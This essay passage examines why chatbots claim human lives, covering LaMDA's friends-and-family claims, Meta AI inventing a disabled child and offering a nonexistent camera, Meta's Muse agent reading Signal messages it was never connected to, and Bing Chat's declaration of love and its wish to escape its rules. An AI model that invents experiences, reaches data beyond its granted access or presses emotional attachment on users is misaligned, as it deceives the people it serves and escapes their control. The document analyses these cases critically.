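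In PersonaChat and Multi-Session Chat, paid workers received a persona and chatted as that person, so a model trained on these datasets learns from people inventing a life on request. That may be why the personas had the worst results.

In Empathetic Dialogues, one person described something that had happened to them and the other responded. The survey covered only the responder's lines, and about 90% of these were possible for a machine, the most encouraging figure of any dataset. A sympathetic listener mostly asks questions and acknowledges the answers, which doesn't require personal experiences such as a childhood or a hospital stay. Developers of consoling chatbots therefore have less need to invent a biography than the chit-chat data suggest.

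These percentages measure opinion, and not very reliably. Only 47% of the surveys passed the quality checks, each question had about four ratings, and all the raters reported living in the United States. When people were asked to explain low ratings, the largest group of explanations, 80 out of 215, was too unclear to classify. In another 25, people wrote that machines cannot have feelings or preferences, which is as much a philosophical position as an observation. The type of machine made surprisingly little difference. Excluding MultiWOZ, lines averaged 3.62 for the robot and 3.48 for the chatbot, although a robot with arms and legs could do many things that a phone app could not.

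Gros and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that it was an AI would help. They gave several versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a prompt that introduced the speaker as an AI assistant, followed by 40 openings that had tended to draw poorly rated replies. Raters judged about 17% of the largest version's answers impossible for an AI, with a plausible range of 8 to 25%. In this small sample, models with around a billion parameters did neither better nor worse than those with 175 billion, so the results don't suggest that larger models learn on their own to avoid such answers.

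### LaMDA's friends and family

The best-known case of a chatbot claiming to have a human life involved LaMDA, a family of models that Google built for conversation. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words, including more than a billion dialogues (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*).

Google's researchers knew about the problem of bland replies. They cited GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% on a test of whether replies make sense. So they also had crowdworkers judge whether LaMDA's replies were specific and interesting. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" scores zero for specificity because it could answer many other messages. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores one.

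LaMDA learned to predict these judgements and used its predictions to pick a reply. The system wrote several candidates, threw out those it rated unsafe, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose the candidates are "Me too" and "Me too! I watched the final with my sister." If the first has probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second has 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6, the first scores 2.95 and the second 4.25, so the chatbot sends the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a ranking that rewards detail can favour a reply that makes up a relative, if nothing else counts against it.

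Google trained LaMDA to check facts. Crowdworkers marked claims that needed support, looked them up and rewrote the replies, and the model learned to do the same with a search tool. But the researchers exempted statements that LaMDA made on behalf of an improvised persona, giving the example "I baked three cakes last week". A search engine could not verify such a claim, and Google wanted a model that could play roles. In one test, a single opening line led LaMDA to answer as Mount Everest, and raters found 91% of its replies consistent with that role. It sometimes slipped and referred to Everest in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues thought this was probably because most of the training data shows people acting as people.

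Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, and a collaborator interviewed LaMDA in March 2022. When the interviewers ask in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) what gives it pleasure or joy, LaMDA answers, "Spending time with friends and family in happy and uplifting company." It calls itself a social person, says it gets lonely when it goes days without talking to anyone, and says it meditates daily. Later it says it craves more interaction and needs people to accept it as a real person.

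Taken at face value, this is an almost perfect description of sociability, which is a disposition to seek company and to feel distress without it. Lemoine took it seriously. In his introduction, he conceded that nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient, but argued that its case for being a person deserved examination. He was struck by how often it expressed a wish to be known and heard, sometimes without prompting. According to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022), he believed that it thought and felt like a human child, and compared it to a child who happened to know physics.

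Lemoine told LaMDA that it often claimed experiences he knew it had not had, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA replied, "I am trying to empathize." It said such stories were its way of telling someone that it understood their feeling because it had felt or acted similarly in a similar situation.

People do sometimes stretch a story to show sympathy, so this is a plausible motive for a person. It has two weaknesses as an explanation of LaMDA. First, it relies on a similar situation in the past, which is just what Lemoine had questioned, so it supports one doubtful experience with another. Second, it is another reply from the same model. People caught embellishing a story often say they were trying to be kind, and a model trained on human dialogue would produce that excuse whether or not it described what went on inside the model. The training can explain the stories without relying on LaMDA's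 own account. Human conversation is full of such stories, the ranking favoured specific replies, and the fact-checking did not cover personas.

The claims also conflict. Shortly after LaMDA complains of going days without talking to anyone, Lemoine asks whether it has feelings that humans lack. It replies that it has never experienced loneliness as humans do, because it does not have their days of separation. Days may pass between conversations, but the model runs only when somebody writes, so it is not waiting during that time.

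The interviewers' questions were often leading. Near the start, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. The expected answer is "yes", which LaMDA gives. At another point, he tells LaMDA that he cares about it and will do what he can to make sure others treat it well, and it replies that it likes and trusts him. These replies respond appropriately to what Lemoine said, but they also show how a model can come to agree with another speaker's description of it.

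The published interview combines nine conversations over two days. Lemoine and his collaborator shortened them, changed the order of some exchanges, and edited some of their own questions, marking where they did so. They kept LaMDA's wording but joined some answers where they had typed "continue". According to their notes, LaMDA's personality varied from one conversation to another, and the chat window did not show which version of the model was replying. The published training methods probably explain these replies, but nobody can tell from the interview alone which version produced a given sentence.

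Google rejected Lemoine's conclusion. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and "lots of evidence against it" (BigDATAwire, 2022). InDaily Queensland's *I’m not a robot* (2022) reported that Gabriel also described such systems as imitative, and that Google had placed Lemoine on leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality rules. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, Kahn (2022) wrote that if researchers outside the company could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

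Google also said, in a statement reported by Michigan Public (2022), that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. This is a weak argument, because the number of people unmoved by talking to LaMDA is no better evidence about it than Lemoine's reaction. The argument that LaMDA was imitating people is much stronger, at least for its claims about friends and family. Months before the story broke, Google's researchers had written that LaMDA learned by imitating human performance in conversation, and that people might ascribe a personality to it. The interview does not show whether a system that learns by imitation could also have experiences, which is a separate question.

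### Denials and what remains

Developers began to train models not to make such claims. Abercrombie and colleagues describe how Glaese and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to penalise a chatbot for appearing to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, and for claiming experiences that need a body. Abercrombie and colleagues also give an example of the kind of reply that soon became familiar. Asked "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?", the system answers that, as an AI language model, it has no physical form and cannot feel the sun, but understands that many people enjoy it.

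This reply does much better on the fifth test, whether a system can answer for what it says, since anyone can check that the program has no skin. Abercrombie and colleagues still thought it too human because it uses "I" and claims to understand. Their alternative, which refers to "generative language models" throughout, is more careful but rather stiff.

A model that denies having a body or feelings also learned to do so in training, from examples and scores, much as LaMDA learned to talk about joy from people who felt it. Facts about the hardware support the denial of a body but do not settle whether the model has feelings, and its own denial is not independent evidence that it lacks them.

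Training also did not eliminate claims of a human life. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model at one point told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can do neither. The helpdesk model of 2015 had similarly claimed to have connected to a user's computer, although the Claude model was far more capable and had a real job to do. Shopkeepers do deliver goods to customers, and text about them is full of such promises. A single episode cannot show how common such lapses were, but this one happened well after models had begun to routinely deny having a body. It also happened during a long task in which the model had a role to fill, whereas a direct question about sunshine is likely to prompt the standard denial.

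In *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2026) tested models over several turns and found that most of the human-like behaviours they tracked first appeared after the opening exchange. Tests that ask a single question may therefore miss many of these behaviours.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations and much newer models. The researchers simulated 23,400 chats of up to 20 turns, with one language model playing the user and another the assistant. The assistants included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers labelled each message for whether the writer treated either party as having a mind. For example, an assistant that writes "I think that's smart" counts as attributing a mind to itself.

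How often assistants did this depended heavily on their instructions. Telling assistants to put the user's comfort first and go along with what the user said raised the share of such messages by 15.2 percentage points over a neutral assistant. Telling them to encourage the user's independence lowered it by 8.6 points, partly because that instruction also told them not to discuss feelings of their own. Assistants also wrote as if they had a mind 10.9 points more often just after the user had treated them as having one. The reverse effect, of assistants' messages on users' messages, was only 2.1 points. Yan and colleagues noted an innocent explanation for part of this difference, since a user who asks "What do you think?" is inviting a reply that begins "I think".

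The same pattern appears in Lemoine's interview, where the claims grew out of questions that assumed there was somebody to answer them. But the two kinds of claim differ in whether a system can defend them. "I think that's smart" can be a conventional way to give an assessment, and a system can back it up by explaining what is smart about the plan. It cannot defend "I spent Saturday with my sister" in either way. The study counts claims of the first kind and does not show how often current assistants make the second.

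The users in the study were also language models following a description, and their behaviour varied greatly with the model. They treated the assistant as having a mind in 17.8% of messages when one model played the user, and in 52.9% when another did. The automatic labels agreed well with those of two trained coders, though the final check covered only 30 messages for each kind of attribution. Yan and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to test on people.

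One result concerns what the assistant knew about the user, as opposed to how it talked about itself. In half of the set-ups, the assistant received five everyday facts about the user, such as a job and working hours, with a note that they came from earlier sessions. The simulated user did not know the assistant had them. By Clark's definition, the facts were not common ground, because only the assistant knew that both had them. Two of the models playing users noticed, and in about 8 to 9% of their messages they asked how the assistant knew. A friendlier style had barely changed how much users treated the assistant as having a mind, but the unexplained knowledge increased this in those two models.

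## Meta AI in a parents' group

By April 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had begun adding an assistant called Meta AI to Facebook groups. That month it told a story to a group of parents who had been talking among themselves, whereas LaMDA had told its stories to people who had chosen to talk to it.

A parent in a private group for New York City families asked whether anyone had experience of a "2e" child in the city's gifted and talented programmes, especially the citywide ones and those in District 3. A "2e", or "twice exceptional", child is academically gifted and also has a learning or developmental disability. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the top-ranked comment came from Meta AI. "I have a child who is also 2e," it wrote, and described a happy experience at The Anderson School, with knowledgeable teachers and a challenging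 curriculum. It added that it had heard mixed reviews of the District 3 programmes.

The comment shows excellent uptake, covering both kinds of programme the parent had named and even suggesting a visit to the schools. But its praise for a school's teachers came from a parent who did not exist, and such praise is useful because the person giving it has met the teachers.

The comment appeared under the name Meta AI, and some members confronted the chatbot. "Apologies for the mistake!" it replied, adding that it was "just a large language model" and had no experiences or children. The Associated Press, which saw screenshots of the exchange, reported that the comments later disappeared (Newsday, 2024). One member, who studies AI, said the chatbot clearly could not tell a helpful answer from one that people would find insensitive or meaningless coming from a machine.

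The same story describes a second case, in a forum near Boston where people give away things they no longer want. A member asked for certain items, and exactly one hour later Meta AI offered a "gently used" Canon camera and a portable air conditioner that it had "never ended up using", though it had neither. In one way this is worse than inventing a child, because an offer commits whoever makes it to hand over the item if the other person accepts.

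### An hour's silence and a likely answer

These comments had two separate causes. The first was a rule about when the model ran. According to Facebook's help page, as reported by Newsday, Meta AI joined a group conversation when someone invited it or when a member's question had gone an hour without a reply. A group's administrators could switch this off. The interval in the Boston case strongly suggests that the one-hour rule triggered the comment. The reports do not give the interval in the parents' group, but Newsday describes the chatbot as inserting itself into the conversation, which suggests that nobody had tagged it.

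The second cause was the tendency already seen in LaMDA, in this case to write what members of such groups write. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, pointed out in Discover Magazine that the likely answer in a support group draws on personal experience and offers sympathy, while in a group for unwanted goods it might well offer a used camera. Her explanation is an inference, not based on the instructions Meta gave the model, but it fits both cases, since the assistant invented a child in the parents' group and a camera in the group for unwanted goods.

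The two causes also made each other worse. Suppose a group has 30,000 members, 30 have a 2e child in one of these programmes, and ten of those parents answer the question. Only one member in a thousand could truthfully write "I have a child who is also 2e", yet nearly every comment will contain something like it. The other members scroll past without writing anything. A model trained on comments therefore learns what people write when they answer but very little about when they choose not to. Here, anyone without such a child should have kept quiet, but the rule made the model answer because no one else had.

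Changing either cause alone would have changed the outcome:

| | Model writes what members write | Model writes only what an assistant can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs after an hour without a reply** | An uninvited comment about an imaginary child | An uninvited comment with public facts about the programmes |
| **Runs only when someone tags it** | No comment on this post, but an imaginary child may turn up when someone does tag it | Public facts for a member who asked for them |

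The AI Incident Database's *Meta's AI Chatbots Are Reportedly Entering Online Support Communities Uninvited* classifies the harm as unintentional misinformation caused mainly by AI. This description fits the assistant's imaginary child, but it fits the timing of its reply less well, because Meta had deliberately set the assistant to answer after an hour.

Fiesler objected to uninvited chatbots in these groups regardless of their accuracy. She recalled a story from Howard Rheingold's 1993 book on an early online community. Rheingold asked what to do about a tick on his baby's scalp, and someone with first-hand experience answered before the paediatrician's office rang back. The speed impressed him, and so did the sense of security that came from knowing real people were there. Parents who want a list of programmes can use a search engine. They ask a group because they want to hear from other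 parents, and a comment from Meta AI cannot give them that.

The model's tuning may have mattered too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that week that some people found the company's previous model "a little stiff and sanctimonious" and that its assistant was loosening up. The Associated Press linked the invented experiences to this change but did not establish which version wrote the comments.

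### Assistants that write first

Meta later tested chatbots that send private messages first. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes the project, known as Omni, which Business Insider uncovered in July 2025 and which involved characters that users create in Meta's AI Studio. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message from one of them, "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character writes that it hopes the user is having "a harmonious day" and that it "wanted to check in" about any new favourite soundtracks. According to The Decoder, a character could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and had to stop if the person ignored it.

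OpenAI took a different approach with Pulse, a feature it announced in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT did research overnight based on the user's past chats and feedback, then presented the results as a set of cards the next day. Students who tried it early told OpenAI that it became useful once they started telling it what they wanted to see.

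OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that such features work best when users can steer them, and directs people to scheduled tasks, in which the user asks for a briefing and sets the time. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) adds that a task can also monitor the web or a user's connected apps. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Scheduled tasks rollout* (2026), monitoring tasks send a notification only when something meaningful has changed.

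By late October 2026, some users in the United States could also text with Dots, OpenAI's always-available agents. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reports that a Dot can text its user first with news about an assigned task. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT's Dots Can Now Send You Texts, Photos And Voice Messages* (2026) adds that a Dot can text only its own user and cannot see that person's other text conversations. These limits would have kept a Dot out of the parents' group.

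| System | What leads to a message | Who chose the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in groups | A tag, or a question without a reply for an hour | A member, or Meta |
| Meta's AI characters | Recent contact of at least five messages | Meta |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A new day | OpenAI, though users could switch it off |
| ChatGPT monitoring tasks | A change that the system judges meaningful | The user, who says what to watch |
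| Dots | News about an assigned task | The user, who assigns the task |

Good timing also depends on what an assistant should know. GSMinfo's *ШІ-агент Meta прочитав листування в Signal, до якого не мав доступу*, a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters investigation, describes how Meta's Muse agent reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a private messaging app. The reminder would have been thoughtful from a friend who knew about the message, but the employee had never connected Muse to Signal. Tests showed that Muse could read messages through notifications on Android, and through accessibility functions and screen recording on a Mac. Meta called such cases isolated and said that the agent used only permissions people had granted. The employee had more reason to ask how the assistant knew than the simulated users in Yan and colleagues' study, who had asked how an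 assistant knew about their jobs.

### Deciding when to speak

A system that decides for itself when to speak has to weigh the value of a welcome message against the cost of an unwelcome one. Suppose a welcome message does an amount of good *b*, an unwelcome one does an amount of harm *c*, and *p* is the probability that the message will be welcome. Speaking is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

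which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). If an unwelcome message does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the system should speak only when it is more than 80% sure. Meta's rule for groups estimated nothing of this kind. It treated an hour's silence as a sign that any answer would help, though the few parents who could answer may simply have been at work.

In some research systems, the AI makes more of the decision about when to speak. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which an AI produces inner thoughts alongside a conversation and uses scores for its "intrinsic motivation" to decide when to take part. This replaces a fixed waiting time with an assessment of whether the AI has something to add. The designers still chose how the score is computed, and calling it motivation does not show that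 the system wants to talk.

Yun and colleagues studied how such initiative feels to users. Over a month, 22 adults had about 192 chats with Day, a chatbot using conversational strategies that the researchers had not disclosed. Participants decided when each chat began and ended, but Day opened with lines such as "yo! how was the meeting?" When Day persisted with one subject, participants thought it more intentional and sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers then revealed Day's instructions, which left some participants feeling more in control and others disenchanted.

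The participants were partly right. Day influenced where the conversations went, and its choice of words depended on what people told it. But the participants could not see that the researchers had written its aims in advance.

A timed message may show no initiative. Someone who calls a friend on their birthday because of a reminder still shows some, since they set the reminder and could have ignored it. Meta AI had not chosen the timing, and the published rule gave it no option to stay silent. One can test for initiative by keeping the timer the same and changing the circumstances. If the system would write whether or not it had anything worth writing, the initiative belongs to whoever set the timer. A monitoring task that checks air fares every morning but writes only when they drop shows more initiative, because its own assessment helps determine whether the user hears from it.

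By this check, the task that monitors air fares shows more initiative than the Maestro of Movie Magic would if it sent its message whenever Meta's conditions were met. But only the Maestro writes as if it wants company. A system can therefore decide carefully when to send a message without being sociable, and a sociable message may involve no such decision.

### The apology

When members of the parents' group confronted Meta AI, it did what a person in its position should do and apologised. An apology is a good test because people know fairly well what a serious one involves. The philosopher Nick Smith listed twelve features of the weightiest kind, which he called a categorical apology. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, use his list to assess chatbots. Its main requirements come under four headings:

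- *Acknowledging the wrong.* The apology states what happened, names the harm and the principle that made it wrong, and reaches the person harmed.
- *Regret.* It is sincere and unconditional, and comes with fitting emotions such as guilt and sympathy.
- *Answerability.* Whoever apologises is responsible for the wrong, accepts the blame and treats the victim as a moral agent.
- *Commitment to change.* The person makes amends and does not do it again.

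Meta AI's apology reached the group and corrected the central falsehood, but "mistake" is a mild word for inventing a disabled child. "Just a large language model" explains the error but also sounds like an excuse. The words the Associated Press quoted do not withdraw the praise for The Anderson School or the doubts about District 3, and they include no promise to do better.

Much of this could be said of a person who mumbles "sorry" and hurries off. Smith meant his list as an ideal, so an apology can fall well short of it and still be genuine. Magnus and colleagues accept this, but go further and argue that chatbots cannot apologise at all. They think a chatbot can at best produce a rote apology, like a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering a call.

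Their first argument concerns language. Apologising, like delivering a verdict, is an act performed with words, and it requires the right standing and attitudes. In particular, an apology needs the first-person recognition that *I* did this. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots write "I" only because their training text is full of it. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. Meta AI, for example, commented that it had a child and then that it had no children. The second statement is true, but a model can produce either by predicting what usually comes next. Magnus and colleagues doubt the view of some philosophers that language models have something like beliefs. They add that even a system with beliefs about the world might lack the self-awareness that an apology needs.

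They also consider whether people could usefully pretend that a chatbot apologises. Pretending can be useful with factual claims. A parent who treats "the curriculum is challenging" as an assertion can check whether it is true of the school. Similarly, people use constellations to find a part of the sky without believing that a hunter is up there. But pretending that Meta AI is sorry only encourages further pretence about Meta AI, and the parent learns nothing about schools from it.

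Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies could carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver errors and refused to apologise when it had made none. Current chatbots often fail this test. At the start of a conversation, the researchers told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry before asking what the topic had been.

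Suppose a chatbot apologises for 95% of its errors and in 90% of cases where the user's complaint is unfounded. An apology then multiplies the odds that the chatbot was wrong by 95/90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of an error. If the chatbot apologised in only 5% of the unfounded cases, the factor would be 19. Developers could measure these rates and train chatbots to improve them, so this part of the argument applies to how chatbots behave now, not to what they could ever do.

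The remaining argument is moral. An apology can repair a relationship only if both parties recognise each other as accountable and can intentionally change how they behave. Magnus and colleagues observe that many chatbots keep nothing once a chat closes. This observation is already becoming outdated, since a Dot shares one memory between ChatGPT and text messages. Magnus and colleagues add that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that it had a change of heart.

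A railway company that apologises for cancelled trains has no feelings of its own, and passengers rarely know or care whether its staff regret the cancellations. They want the company to admit what happened, give them a refund and improve the timetable. They can hold it to its word because it has money, keeps records and will still exist next year. If that counts as an apology, guilt and sympathy are not essential to one, and a chatbot's lack of them cannot settle whether it can apologise.

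The comparison does not vindicate Meta AI's apology, however, because Meta AI could not compensate anyone or change the one-hour rule, and apologizing did nothing to stop it from inventing another child in another group. A chatbot whose apology reliably led to a correction would be more like the railway company. For example, the program might store an instruction never to claim to have children and include it in the context of every later conversation. Magnus and colleagues would still find no remorse in such a system, but requiring remorse would also rule out the railway company's apology.

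Meta could do all the things that Meta AI could not, so perhaps the chatbot was apologising on its behalf. A receptionist can apologise for a late doctor, and a bank's recorded "we apologize" is the bank's apology, however perfunctory. In both cases, someone with authority has decided that the organisation is sorry, but no one had done so for Meta AI. When reporters asked Clegg about the exchange, he said he was not aware of it. The chatbot also wrote "I" and gave its own nature as the explanation.

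This reading creates another difficulty for Meta, which can hardly adopt the apology and disown the chatbot's other comments. If the chatbot spoke for the company when it apologised, it presumably also did so when it recommended a school and offered a camera.

Meta's own response was more guarded. Its spokesman, Kevin McAlister, said that the technology was new and "may not always return the response we intend". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta’s AI chatbot is coming to social media* also reports his explanation that users might see a notice in place of some answers: "This answer wasn't useful and was removed. We'll continue to improve Meta AI." In this notice, the company vaguely promises improvement but expresses no regret, and "wasn't useful" is an odd description of an untrue answer. The chatbot had admitted the falsehood and used the word "apologies", although it could not promise anything.

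Meta can choose to apologise for its chatbot. Robby Starbuck, a campaigner against corporate diversity programmes, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had falsely claimed he took part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and faced a criminal charge. Blaze Media's *Meta apologizes after anti-DEI reporter files multimillion-dollar lawsuit over false claims* reports that Meta itself apologised.

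## Bing Chat's declaration of love

Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, declared its love for a newspaper columnist only after a long conversation, whereas Meta AI invented its child in a single comment. The earlier part of the conversation explains much of Bing Chat's declaration.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to Bing Chat for more than two hours on Valentine's Day. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) includes the whole transcript. Roose sent 61 messages, and the chatbot declared its love in reply to the 44th.

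### From search to a secret

In his third message, Roose asked whether the chatbot's code name was Sydney, which developers had used while building it, according to Fortune (2023). He then asked how it felt about its rules, what ability it would like to have and what caused it stress. In his fifteenth message, he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people repress, and asked what Bing's was like. Bing summarised Jung's idea from the web and wrote that it was just a chat mode, but that perhaps it did have a shadow self. Roose asked it to tap into that feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive.

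Roose kept to this subject for a dozen messages. When he asked Bing to go on "as a friend", it called him pushy, and in its next reply it told him to go away. He apologised and asked if they could be friends, and it agreed. Bing then made up some gossip about engineers called Alice, Bob and Carol. A little later, it ended a reply by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He wrote that he trusted and liked it. Bing called him one of its favourite users and asked if it could tell him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone".

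Bing Chat's secret was that it was not Bing. "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you," it wrote. Roose had introduced the name Sydney himself, the two had been assuring each other of their friendship, and love is a common secret in fiction, but the declaration seemed unprompted to him.

Roose then tried several times to change the subject. When he suggested films, Bing said it wanted to watch romantic ones with him. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it listed Python, C++ and Java, then said it regretted not knowing the language of love. He mentioned a lovely Valentine's dinner with his wife, and it told him the dinner had been boring. It gave an ordinary answer only when he asked for help buying a rake, advising him on handles and tines. Roose thanked it and said he had nothing else to discuss but felt that Bing did, and it returned to the subject of love.

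Bing constantly reused Roose's wording in its replies. When he promised that he was not in love, it promised that he was, and when he accused it of "love-bombing", it offered "love-learning" instead. But it ignored his requests to change the subject.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on length

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why Bing had confessed its love, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft had not designed. The company thought long sessions made the model lose track of which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking.

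Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. A turn, in its count, is one message from the user and one reply. Microsoft's update to *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session, and TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* dates the change to 17 February. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported a small increase the following Tuesday, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) a larger one in June. Each limit would have ended Roose's conversation before the declaration:

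| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day | Roose's last message under this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 | A request to see Bing's rules |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 | A question about how it felt about its rules |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 | A question about whether they could be friends |

The first limit made little difference to most users. According to Microsoft, the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But when Microsoft first raised the limit, it acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back and said that only a handful of long sessions had caused the trouble.

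At the end of each session, the user had to click a broom icon to clear the conversation. This fix removed the text without changing the model, which suggests that Microsoft thought the problem was in the text.

### How a conversation feeds on itself

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that whenever a user wrote to Bing, the program sent the model the new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. The model's parameters did not change during Roose's conversation, so apart from chance in the sampling, the large difference between the fifth and fiftieth replies had to come from this text, much of which was Bing's own earlier output. If a speaker has been emotional for ten turns, a model that has learned to continue dialogue will usually keep that speaker emotional in the next one.

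A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that the next reply must come from one of two characters, a helpful search assistant or a lonely machine. The opening instructions describe the assistant and make it 99 times as likely. Each exchange then multiplies the odds of the lonely machine by however much better the exchange suits that character. Here are four invented exchanges, with invented numbers:

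| What happens | Multiplier | Odds of the lonely machine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a film about robots, and the reply names one | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The user asks if the chatbot ever feels like that robot, and the reply admits that it sometimes does | 6 | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| The user is sorry to hear this, and the reply thanks them for being the first to ask | 10 | 60 to 99 | 38% |
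| The user enjoys talking to it, and the reply says it has hoped to hear that | 4 | 240 to 99 | 71% |

The instructions favour the assistant as strongly at the end as at the start, but the conversation now outweighs them. The second exchange matters most because its reply depended on chance. If the program had sampled "No, I'm a search tool", that exchange would have favoured the assistant, and the user would have had nothing to be sorry about.

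The instructions may also lose influence as the text grows. If they take up 300 words and each exchange adds 150, they make up a third of the text after four exchanges and less than 5% after 43. Influence does not simply follow word count, but *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and others (not the Li who studied dull replies) in which models given a persona in a system prompt kept to it noticeably less well within a few turns. Li and others attributed this to "attention decay", meaning that the model drew less and less on the system prompt when choosing its next words.

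In Roose's transcript, the chatbot ended thirteen replies in a row, from the 46th to the 58th, by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. After a few repetitions, the same three questions were the most likely ending for the next reply, so the pattern sustained itself. Roose's request for help buying a rake broke the sequence, probably because it was a definite task and because the program added search results about rakes to the model's input.

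### Playing a part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed a way to describe such conduct without attributing human wishes to the software. In their account, a chatbot plays a character that the opening instructions outline and the conversation develops or overwrites. It draws on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data. Bing's behaviour that February was one of their examples. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so a chatbot with the right prompting will play the rejected lover. It can also play a machine that turns on its makers, which is just as familiar from science fiction.

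Shanahan and colleagues thought a language model was more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied one role in advance. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) had already applied that comparison to Roose's conversation. Improvisers accept what their partners offer, and Bing accepted the shadow self, the friendship and the chance to share a secret that Roose offered.

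Shanahan and colleagues also argue that the model need not settle on a single character, which they explain with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot asked to think of an object usually chooses nothing and just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say the object was a teapot. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a bucket, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. Each answer shrinks the set of remaining possibilities, which Shanahan and colleagues call a superposition.

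Characters work the same way. In the invented conversation about robots, the assistant character still has a probability of 29% after four exchanges, so a request for a recipe could easily bring it back. Similarly, Bing may have had no particular secret in mind when it asked Roose if it could tell him one.

Only later training keeps a model to the assistant's side of a dialogue, and this can fail. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, uses one neural network to take in and produce speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare instances during testing in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In an example described by The Decoder, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

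OpenAI does not say why this happened, but the simplest explanation is that the model continued into the other speaker's next line. A person does not do this by accident in conversation, because they are one of the two speakers. OpenAI trained the model on examples in approved voices and added a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

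### Looking for a hidden wish

The rival reading of Roose's conversation is that he wore down Bing's restraint and found out what it really wanted. He encouraged this reading by asking about a shadow self, which is by definition hidden. But he soon dropped it, writing that in the light of day he knew Sydney was not sentient and that the model had been guessing at suitable answers. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a user who provokes a chatbot into threats has learned that the model can support unpleasant characters, but they deny that it has a "true authentic voice" underneath.

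The two readings make different predictions, which someone with access to the model could test by regenerating replies. Shanahan and colleagues suggest such a test for false statements. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers each time, whereas one with wrong information in its parameters will keep giving the same wrong answer. For Bing, the test would be to generate the 44th reply a hundred times. If the secret were sometimes love, sometimes a plan to escape and sometimes a fear of being switched off, it would be hard to argue that Roose had uncovered a particular wish.

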